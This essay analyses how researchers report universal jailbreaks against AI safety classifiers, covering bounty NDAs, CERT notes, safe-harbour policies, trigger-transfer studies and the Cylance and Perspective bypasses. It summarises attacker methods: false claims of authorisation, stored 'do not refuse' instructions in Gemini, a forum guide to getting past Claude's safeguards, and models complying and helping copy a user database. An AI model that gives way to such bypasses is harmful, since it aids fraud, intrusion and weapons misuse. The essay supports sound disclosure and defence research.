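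Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's Constitutional Classifiers and draws out detailed information about biological threats. Participants receive a set of test questions and free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that the company has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely, so it can warn a competitor about a jailbreak without the finder's permission.

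Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the two bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own descriptions mention only biology. Someone with a universal trigger for questions about chemical weapons may therefore have no paid way to report it. Both companies also judge the whole system's answers, so a trigger that gets every request past the classifier would probably earn nothing if the model then refused to answer.

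### Channels that leave room to publish

Anthropic also accepts reports from people who have not signed an agreement. In January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, with no mention of an NDA or a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that researchers outside the bounties had no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly to a developer. If the form was still open then, their claim was too strong. But Anthropic did not explain on that page what would happen to a report or when its sender could publish.

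Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives one email address for reporting other jailbreaks, and the company's 2026 bounty rules give a different one. This may partly explain why many of the AI researchers who spoke to the *FLARE-AI* team did not know that Anthropic and OpenAI had reporting channels, or which one to use.

Anthropic's most open programme covers cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic announced it in June 2026, after the dispute with the US government, and said it was setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

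Finders can also estimate how Anthropic will assess their report. Anthropic has published its draft severity scale and a list of what the cyber classifiers should block, such as requests for ransomware. The biological bounty, however, uses an internal grading rubric.

| Channel | Who may submit | Harms covered | Payment | NDA | Telling other affected companies | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
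| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Biological | $50,000, or less for partial success | Yes | Unclear | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Biological | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's open form | Anyone | Biological | None mentioned | None mentioned | No rule given | No rule given |
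| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Anyone | Cyberattacks | None | No | Allowed | Allowed once the timing is coordinated |
| Google, Meta and xAI's vulnerability programmes | Jailbreaks excluded | – | – | – | – | – |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure, since Anthropic had just lost the use of its newest models over a cyber jailbreak. The type of harm could also explain part of the difference. The answers that a biological jailbreak produces may be dangerous in themselves, and a software patch cannot protect people from a pathogen. This is a good reason to keep the prompt and the answers secret, but it does not explain why participants are forbidden to describe a jailbreak even in general terms after Anthropic has fixed it.

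### Why most programmes exclude jailbreaks

AI companies also run bounties for ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that exposes another user's account. Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its general bounty exclude jailbreaks. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems such as hijacked AI agents. That bounty also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns on particular harms.

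OpenAI's earlier rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for companies, gave the reason that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google similarly argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It therefore considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution, and relies on the reporting tools in its products instead.

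Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content and a form for reporting content that is illegal in the user's country. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak works, and Google did not guarantee that it would act on a report. They also found that Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI asks people to report problems with its models by email.

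The argument that jailbreaks are not discrete bugs is much weaker for a universal trigger. A trigger is an exact text that defeats a particular classifier, and the developer can start by blocking that text. OpenAI's public bounty already makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a description that could fit a trigger well.

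Companies have good reason to limit what they accept. OpenAI does not want to pay for prompts that make a chatbot rude, and checking poor reports takes time away from serious ones. But a company could require a trigger to work on, for example, half of a fixed list of dangerous requests, then test submissions automatically and close most of the weak ones without reading them.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from inviting reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help people prove negligence. Nobody has shown that this is why Google, Meta or SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks.

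### What non-disclosure agreements protect

An NDA gives a company some protection against a participant who wants to post a working trigger before the fix is ready. It also lets the company share more with testers. Anthropic's participants see the questions it uses to grade jailbreaks, and a leak would let outsiders prepare for the test. Without an NDA, a company might give testers less access, and they would then find fewer flaws.

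A finder could describe a trigger in general terms after the fix, without revealing its text, and still preserve these benefits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public, because neither policymakers nor users can find out how often safeguards fail. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a participant who knows otherwise cannot correct them.

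A participant whose submission Anthropic rejects may be in the worst position. The disclosure ban covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities", with no exception for those Anthropic decides not to reward, so the participant could end up with no payment, no right to publish and no assurance that anyone will fix the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought an NDA was too much to ask. A few comments cannot show how many skilled people NDAs deter, but those who are deterred may publish on social media instead, which the NDA was meant to prevent.

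Abolishing the bounties would also have a drawback. Anthropic has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. It would be better to limit what the agreements cover and how long they last, and to include the exceptions Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for warning governments and other affected developers. Ideally, the agreements would also let finders appeal to an independent expert. The developer would lose some control over bad publicity, but the trigger's text could stay secret.

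In *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "LISP Documentation Transform" Tactic*, the bounty programme 0DIN gives the public a short summary and reserves the full prompts, variants and signatures for detecting the attack for paying customers. This lets companies other than the developer test their own defences. But 0DIN has to check its customers carefully, since an attacker who subscribed would receive prompts that may still work.

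### Giving a number to a weakness that many models share

Software flaws often receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that everyone can use for the same flaw. A company can look up the number to see which versions of a product are affected and whether a patch exists.

In 2019, this system was applied to a classifier through a CVE entry for Proofpoint's email filter, CVE-2019-20634. The filter wrote its scores into email headers. Researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the classifier on them, and used the copy to work out how to write emails that the real filter would score favourably. The entry identifies a product and a specific information leak, so Proofpoint had something definite to change. Hiding the scores makes this attack harder but does not make the classifier robust. For example, the later attack by the UK's AI Security Institute relies only on whether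 a system blocks each input.

In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, published a note about a far broader weakness. It covers every neural network that developers train as a classifier by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Let $f$ be such a classifier and $x$ an input that it labels $y$. According to CERT/CC, an attacker can find an altered input $x'$ such that

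$$\|x - x'\| < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a limit on the size of the change and $y'$ is a label of the attacker's choice. For a safety classifier, $y$ would be "harmful" and $y'$ "harmless".

This formula describes an ordinary adversarial example. A universal trigger is harder to find, although it need not be a small change. CERT/CC's note therefore does not establish that every safety classifier has a universal trigger.

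CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It recommended training classifiers on adversarial examples and surrounding them with other defences. It warned that hiding the information attackers use to guide their search does not work on its own once attackers know it is being hidden. It notified no companies, because the weakness was not specific to any product. The note has a severity score of zero, but all the underlying factors are blank.

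An identifying number for such a general weakness gives people a common reference and serves as a warning to buyers not to trust a classifier too much. But it does not help buyers choose between products, since nearly all the products use the same training method. There is also no single patch that would let CERT/CC declare the problem solved.

Five years later, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) took on a narrower problem in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which describes two jailbreaks that two people had reported. One worked on eight services and the other on seven, with almost the same wording on each. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, giving the companies between 17 and 50 days' notice. It explained in general terms how the jailbreaks worked but did not print complete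 prompts.

Few independent researchers could have contacted seven companies so easily, but the published record is too confusing for a customer to tell which products were safe. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek's service among those affected by the first jailbreak, but elsewhere lists the company as "not affected" by it. It also reports that various vendors had made statements and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement.

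An identifier would be more useful if it referred to one trigger and specific versions of a classifier. People running a downloaded classifier could then check whether their copy was affected. Customers of a hosted classifier usually cannot choose the version they use, but they would have a lasting record that it failed and when the developer claimed to have fixed it.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

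*FLARE-AI* is meant to make this kind of coordination easier. Its creators consulted 49 people from 32 organisations and asked security researchers to try early versions by reporting flaws they had found. Researchers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Existing forms range from seven fields (OpenAI's Bugcrowd form) to 53 (a form run by the research organisation MITRE).

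The finder first answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the answers determine which questions appear next. Only six fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and the finder chooses who receives it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that submissions can go directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. A finder with no contacts at AI companies can therefore reach several of them without first joining a bounty and signing its NDA.

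OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the tool, but this does not oblige them to act on the reports they receive. *FLARE-AI* surveys 12 existing reporting systems and finds that nine allow public disclosure. This makes disclosure look easier than it is for someone with a trigger, because one of the nine is Google's, which sends reports about prohibited content elsewhere. Of the 12 systems, eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations, and only three accept anonymous reports.

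In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute also discussed how to adapt the disclosure of software vulnerabilities to AI safeguards. The UK's involvement could help with triggers that affect companies in several countries, since the people who find them may not want to rely on American organisations alone.

Companies can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. This is the obvious route for a jailbreak reported under an NDA, because Anthropic's bounty terms let the company share a finding that its finder cannot. But the agreement covers only members, and outsiders cannot check whether a report reached the other companies. Publishing figures on how much members use the agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave request, would partly solve this. Finders would still not know what happened to a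 particular trigger, so companies should also tell them which competitors they have warned.

### The legal risk of testing without permission

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warns that leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, so people who attempt a jailbreak risk losing their accounts or even facing legal action before they have anything to report. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules.

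Some companies already made such promises to people looking for software flaws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* objected that these promises generally did not cover safety research, and that companies such as Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. However, Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models if researchers disclosed what they found, though without an explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

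Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy still leaves researchers who find a trigger in an awkward position. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. In the same document, Anthropic invites people to email jailbreaks. One added sentence could remove the doubt this creates, but as the policy stands, a cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that Anthropic welcomes the report and promises nothing about the testing that produced it.

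In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounties, released a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on earlier protections, including a US Justice Department policy on good-faith security research. HackerOne had also asked the department to explain how that policy applies to AI. If developers all adopted the same text, researchers would not have to interpret a different promise from each one.

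But a company can waive only its own claims. If a researcher tries the same trigger on three companies' products and only one has adopted the safe harbour, the other two can still close the researcher's accounts or sue. A company also cannot authorise somebody to hold illegal material, so a researcher who bypasses an image classifier that blocks child sexual abuse material could commit a crime by keeping or sending the evidence. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 reporting systems and found that only one gave guidance on this.

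Developers may worry that attackers who are caught will claim to be researchers. Advance registration helps. Anthropic requires participants in its general bounty to use a HackerOne email address for any accounts they create and to label their traffic, which makes them easier to distinguish from other users. But someone who comes across a bypass while working on something else has had no chance to register, so a safe harbour should also protect people who stop once they have confirmed a bypass and report it promptly.

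## Do published triggers keep working on deployed classifiers?

People who want to withhold working triggers assume that a reader could copy one and use it on a live system. That depends on how well triggers transfer to other systems and how long they keep working after publication, and the evidence on both is patchy. Fixed triggers often fail to transfer, and a developer can block a known trigger within days, but slightly altered versions may keep working for much longer.

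### How well triggers transfer

Wallace and colleagues warned in 2019 that universal attacks often transfer from one model to another. Zou and colleagues' 2023 results on commercial chatbots persuaded many researchers that this was true of language models too.

Meade and colleagues tested the idea on 13 downloadable language models. They used Zou and colleagues' search method to make triggers 20 tokens long, and allowed each search up to 24 hours. They made three triggers on each model or small group of models, added them to 25 harmful requests and counted the harmful answers. Some models answer harmful requests without any trigger, so the team measured the increase:

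$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. If a model gives harmful answers to five of the 25 requests without the trigger and 15 with it, ASR rises by 40 percentage points, from 20% to 60%.

The team first made triggers on the models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues. These triggers transferred to some models but not others, and on six of the 13 the average increase was close to zero. Developers had trained those six by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from judgements about which answers are better, while the other seven had learned mainly by imitating example answers. Triggers did not transfer reliably even between two sizes of Llama 2, and two other search methods did no better.

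The preference-optimised models were also hard to attack directly. Triggers made on the larger Llama 2 model raised its own rate of harmful answers by an average of only four points. In a separate comparison, 100 steps of the search had no effect on two preference-optimised models but raised the rate by at least 40 points on models trained by imitation. Several of the imitation-trained models had looked almost as safe in ordinary tests. The type of training may not fully explain the difference, because a small model that the team trained by preference optimisation was as easy to attack as its imitation-trained counterpart.

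Meade and colleagues repeated part of Zou and colleagues' experiment and got similar figures on most of the same models, so they attribute their different conclusion to their wider choice of models. Their triggers also transferred to GPT-3.5, though rarely to GPT-4. They gave these two results little weight because OpenAI might have quietly patched the models or placed filters around them.

A published trigger can be harmful even if triggers transfer poorly on average. A trigger found on a live classifier already works there, so transfer matters only for other companies' products. A trigger found on a laboratory model may also be dangerous if the researcher tried fifty on a commercial filter and published the one that got through. Meade and colleagues claim only that this kind of search does not reliably find transferable triggers, not that none exist.

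The experiments also provide little evidence about transfer between safety classifiers, because the triggers targeted the models' own refusals. There is no obvious reason why a text that makes a chatbot start answering would also make a separate classifier score the request as harmless. But two classifiers with similar training data could share a weakness, and Song and colleagues' triggers for film-review classifiers partly transferred.

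### Tests on guard models

In one experiment in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), adversarial prompts generated with a small Llama model got past four safety classifiers about 82% of the time on average. Two of the classifiers were OpenAI's hosted moderation services, and one of these let through the most prompts of the four. Attackers can therefore prepare prompts on a downloaded model and use them against a classifier they cannot inspect. But this attack generates many different prompts, so the result does not show that one fixed trigger would work as well.

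Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, from Alibaba, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 that Young wrote for the study. The other models also did worse on the new prompts. Developers may have trained their models on the public prompts, in which case publication makes an attack less useful. However, the new prompts were also harder to recognise, because many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research, whereas the public ones were often openly harmful. Young acknowledges that the study cannot separate these explanations.

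Old attacks also still worked. On average, the ten models missed 45.9% of a set of jailbreaks shared online in 2022 and 2023. The models' detection rates for all harmful prompts ranged from 4.5% to 82.0%, so a two-year-old prompt that fails against one company's filter might succeed easily against another's.

Some of these misses may be labelling errors. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) checked a similar collection from the same period and confirmed only 938 of 2,674 prompts as universal jailbreaks. Others were role-play stories or harmless text, and most of the genuine jailbreaks had no harmful request attached, so a guard model that lets such prompts through is not necessarily wrong.

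Piet and colleagues also measured how a detector's accuracy changes over time. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When they retrained the detector every week on labels it had generated itself, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests. Companies can retrain a separate classifier like this far more often than a large language model.

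This result measures how quickly new jailbreaks get past an old detector, rather than how long a published trigger keeps working. It still suggests that most new jailbreaks in 2023 closely resembled earlier ones, and that a developer who trains on a published jailbreak can stop many of its variants. This defense may work less well against triggers, because Piet and colleagues studied jailbreaks written by people and assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. They expected weekly retraining to fail against a completely new technique, and built a second system that was better at spotting unfamiliar attacks such as Zou and colleagues' suffixes. They also relied on website votes to estimate how often people used many of the jailbreaks, and did not test which ones still worked on live products.

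### Nine sentences on Google's toxicity filter

In 2017, researchers published nine insulting sentences with small alterations that made Google's Perspective, a hosted service that scores how toxic a comment is, rate them as harmless. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested the same altered sentences the following year in *All You Need is "Love"*, then tried a new alteration that was just as simple. The table gives the averages of the nine scores they report, on a scale from 0 to 1.

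| Version of the nine sentences | Year of test | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2018 | 0.94 |
| With the alterations published in 2017 | 2017 | 0.14 |
| With the alterations published in 2017 | 2018 | 0.72 |
| With the new alteration | 2018 | 0.34 |

Perspective classed text scoring below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. In 2018, only one of the nine old alterations still brought a sentence below that threshold, but the new one worked on all nine sentences. Most of the published texts had stopped working within about a year, but the classifier was still easy to fool.

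This case doesn't show how long the old texts kept working, because Google could have updated Perspective at any time between the two tests, and for reasons unrelated to the publication. Nine sentences is also a small sample, and the 2017 researchers had altered each one by hand. The new alteration was closer to a universal trigger because the later team applied the same change to every sentence.

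### The Cylance bypass

BlackBerry's Cylance antivirus software used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, two researchers at the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber added a set of text strings from an online game to malicious programs. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), about 84% of 384 malicious files then got past the software. The strings meet the definition of a universal trigger, although the classifier judged programs rather than requests to a chatbot.

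The researchers published their method on 18 July but withheld the game's name to give Cylance time for a fix. They had not told the company beforehand. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, explained in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability and had meant to test the idea of relying on AI alone. He also said the project took about a week. A skilled attacker who read the post could therefore probably have repeated the work in days, so telling Cylance first would have been safer.

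Cylance acted quickly once it knew about the bypass. On 21 July, BlackBerry (2019) announced that it had fixed the classifier on its own servers and would update customers' computers within days. It had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It denied that the bypass was universal. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) reports that the company's own tests found a success rate of 50%. Even at that rate, an attacker with several malicious programs could expect to get at least one through.

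Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the flaw. In its note of 1 August, the centre expected the update to stop the researchers' particular strings, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave enough room for tampering. It based this judgement on experience with other neural networks, not on a test of the updated product.

On 7 September, 51 days after its first post about the bypass, Skylight Cyber published the strings that defeated Cylance's antivirus. In an update to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), it reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but the researchers could not check. They had also found that strings from many other games would have worked just as well. Publishing the strings at that point is hard to defend, because the researchers could have warned home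 users about the failure without releasing the exact text that caused it.

### Blocking a text and removing the weakness

Once a developer has blocked an exact text, an attacker may need to change only a few characters to get past the block. Ashkenazy predicted that Cylance could quickly produce a fix like this and that attackers would easily defeat it. He thought that to remove the underlying bias, the company would have to make the classifier depend less on text strings, retrain it and test it thoroughly. Cylance's chief scientist expected retraining to be quick. Ashkenazy replied that the bias towards games was there to prevent false positives, so removing it would probably bring some of them back.

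Retraining on altered examples can stop many variants, but how well it works depends on the classifier and the attack. Gröndahl and colleagues tried it on several research classifiers for hate speech, using a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed posts and false alarms. When they added random common words to hateful posts, one classifier's score fell from 0.70 to 0.27, and retraining restored it to 0.68. But when they altered the boundaries between words, its score fell to zero and retraining raised it only to 0.02, because the classifier processed whole words and could no longer recognise them. A second classifier, which processed individual characters, dropped from 0.75 to 0.54 under the same attack and recovered completely after retraining.

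A developer's success rate against a reported attack therefore does not measure how well the classifier would handle a different technique that exploits the same weakness. Anthropic's figure for its retrained Fable 5 classifier, for example, covers one reported technique.

### Hosted and downloaded classifiers

A fix stops a trigger from working on a hosted classifier, but the trigger may work for years on old copies of a downloadable one. Cylance's software was between the two, because part of it ran on the company's servers and the copies on customers' computers could update themselves. But BlackBerry (2019) promised the automatic fix only to customers "running current versions", and a computer had to connect to Cylance's services to receive it. The home edition was still vulnerable in September, so even a company that controls its own updates may leave some customers exposed.

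When a trigger stops working on a hosted classifier, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer blocked the trigger's text, retrained the classifier, changed the threshold or added another filter.

### Measuring how long a trigger lasts

The most useful evidence would be a daily record of how well published triggers work on live classifiers. Let $p_d$ be the share of harmful test requests that pass the classifier with the trigger on day $d$ after publication, and $q_d$ the share that pass without it. Over the first $n$ days, the trigger's total effect is

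$$L = \sum_{d=0}^{n-1} (p_d - q_d),$$

measured in days on which every request would have failed without the trigger and passed with it. Suppose that 90% of requests pass with a new trigger and 2% without it, and that the developer blocks the exact text after three days. The total is 3 × 0.88, or about 2.6 days. If close variants then let 70% of requests through for another 60 days, they add 60 × 0.68, or about 41 days. A test of the published text alone would miss almost all of this.

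Testers would therefore need to try a fixed set of variants alongside each published trigger, on both hosted classifiers and the older downloadable versions still in use. They would also need to record the classifier's output separately from the chatbot's answer. For comparison, they could run the same tests on triggers that finders had reported privately and never published. If those stopped working just as quickly, publication probably did not prompt the fixes.

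Testing hosted classifiers in this way would require the developers' permission. Young left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers because the companies' terms restrict adversarial testing. A developer could run the tests itself, but an independent body would need to choose the triggers and publish the results, including results for triggers the developer had failed to stop.

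## Do attackers use published bypasses, and would they find them anyway?

Publishing a trigger adds harm only if some of the people who use it could not have bypassed the classifier otherwise. Nobody has counted them. Investigators have documented criminals and a terrorist group using bypasses, but none of the accounts below traces those bypasses to a research paper. Studies of software flaws show how often two people find the same flaw, but an attacker may be able to bypass a classifier with a different trigger from the published one.

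### Boko Haram's trainers

In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study of how Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, uses AI. The study drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes training sessions that foreign operatives held between 2023 and 2025 for the faction aligned with Islamic State. The trainers brought laptops and showed commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak chatbots. Around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

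The methods in these accounts were much simpler than a universal trigger. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, one commander said users could get past a refusal by giving an innocent reason for the question. They also tried other models until one answered.

The trainers may have picked up these methods online, but people can think of an excuse without reading a research paper. A group with foreign trainers, paid subscriptions and spare accounts also depends less on published material than someone working alone. Similarly, Steph Guerra of the research institute RAND, quoted in ADF Magazine, thinks that cutting off key materials and information may stop a lone individual, but that a well-funded group is harder to stop.

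Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, or test the group's methods on current safeguards. Most of the use she describes dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since. But ASIS International also cites tests in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, and attackers don't need a bypass for requests that models already answer.

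### Criminals who wrote their own

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite jailbreaks by Russian cybercriminals as one reason to improve disclosure. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* documents a Russian-speaking fraudster in unusual detail because he accidentally exposed his working files. He ran a Telegram channel for American conspiracy believers and used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords.

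He began by telling Gemini that he was an authorised security tester, and over later sessions he got it to store instructions not to refuse him. He appears to have developed this bypass himself. His results were modest for a campaign with about 17,000 subscribers. He cracked 29 website administrator accounts, broke into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet.

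The cybercriminal's work would have been easy to copy. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes three text files that held the jailbreak prompt and the instructions for running his network of hijacked computers. The files totaled about 5 KB, or roughly two pages of text.

Another Russian speaker did share his methods. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks, follows a user called Trim on a cybercrime forum. In March 2026, Trim posted a free guide to six techniques for getting past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus. He said that his income depended on the techniques and that he wanted to build a reputation. In June he returned with an automated tool built on the bypass, which uses Claude Opus and scans websites for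 weaknesses. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from the tool.

Trim's guide shows that bypasses can spread without help from researchers. Another forum member confirmed the methods in a detailed technical reply, which suggests that attackers do try what they read, although one reply is weak evidence of how many do.

Trim also said he had adapted his tool's system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's request, from a leaked Fable 5 configuration. Maor does not identify the source of the leak, but it may be Pliny the Liberator, who posted what he said were Fable 5's internal instructions that same month. Maor considers the leak dangerous because attackers can write prompts around rules they have read. However, those rules do not show how a separate safety classifier will score a request.

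### Excuses, uncensored models and rented access

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs that attackers left on computers they had used. The researchers found no sophisticated techniques for tricking models. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a similar case, in which researchers recovered over 1,000 sessions from an attacker who easily got past most of the guardrails.

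These logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and more skilled attackers may use better bypasses. One of the Talos cases appears to involve the fraudster Trend Micro investigated, so the two reports partly rest on the same evidence.

Attackers can also avoid the safeguards altogether. One Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs was looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram. After spending a long time trying to persuade one model to help, the attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the work. The attacker's AI agent then copied one app's database, which held records on more than 1,300 users.

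Other people rent access to uncensored AI services. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service called Luciferus that can write malware. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that another service, Kriminal.ai, was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. Kriminal.ai's customers could benefit from a bypass without seeing its text.

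To estimate how many people publication helps, Shevlane and Dafoe subtract those who could have found a bypass themselves. The estimate should also exclude people who could rent a bypass or use an uncensored model good enough for their purposes. A published trigger helps attackers most when the protected model is much more capable than these alternatives.

The documented cases mostly involve hacking, fraud and conventional weapons, and many of the models had weak safeguards. Security professionals also make some of the same requests as criminals, so a criminal's excuse can sound plausible. By contrast, skilled people have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers against biological and chemical weapons, with little success. An excuse is unlikely to work against these classifiers, and a published trigger could give a lone attacker something he could not get otherwise.

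Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and in that case somebody illicitly used a model's answers to train another. Attackers may have failed against these models' stronger safeguards or preferred easier targets. But Fable 5 was available for only part of this period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

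### Attackers do read disclosures

Evidence that attackers use published research is much stronger for software flaws. One attacker in the Talos logs used AI to turn public research and example code for React2Shell, a flaw in web software, into a tool for stealing passwords and access keys. His list of targets had 9,180 entries, and his files contained material from 54 of them. Talos rates him as a novice-to-intermediate programmer and found no sign that he could do original vulnerability research. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about this kind of attacker, who can use discoveries he could not have made himself.

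Anthropic also describes an extortionist who appeared to collect bug-bounty reports while preparing attacks on particular companies. A detailed advisory can therefore help an attacker even if its author meant it for defenders.

The best evidence that jailbreaks circulate is older. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified five that worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for over 100 days.

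People clearly shared and refined working jailbreaks in 2023, so a researcher who withheld a jailbreak then was keeping back one of many. The collection does not show how many of these people wanted to cause harm, and safeguards have changed a great deal since.

### How often two people find the same software flaw

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004; journal version 2005), Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing software flaws leaves attackers with fewer to exploit. If it does, people should discover flaws in a given program less often as it ages. Rescorla examined the records and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for long periods.

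Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, explained the reasoning against publishing security flaws. A large program may have thousands of flaws, so fixing a few hardly reduces the supply. An attacker is therefore unlikely to find the same flaw as a researcher. The researcher does little harm by keeping quiet, but publishing the flaw tells every attacker about it.

Other security specialists doubted that rediscovery was so rare. Cramer (2004) objected on the Bugtraq mailing list that Rescorla had inferred its rarity from the large number of flaws. On another list, a programmer said that in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla conceded that the question needed more study. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws in the operating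 system OpenBSD did shrink, though later work with more data showed that the decline began later and was slower.

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery more directly. In *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports across more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Firefox and Chrome browsers. They estimated that 15% to 20% of the flaws were found independently by at least two parties within a year.

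In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated a much lower rate. They used data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's makers did not know about when the exploits were developed. They checked when other people publicly disclosed the same flaws, and estimated that about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile would be disclosed this way in a year. On average, a flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years before public disclosure.

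The studies differ partly because they counted different flaws. Popular browsers attract many bounty hunters who use similar tools, so duplicate reports are likely. The flaws in a private stockpile may be harder to find. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept it secret, so the true rates are probably higher. Even so, both suggest that most software flaws could go unreported by anyone else during an embargo of a few months, at least before AI made searching easier.

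### What happens to attacks after disclosure

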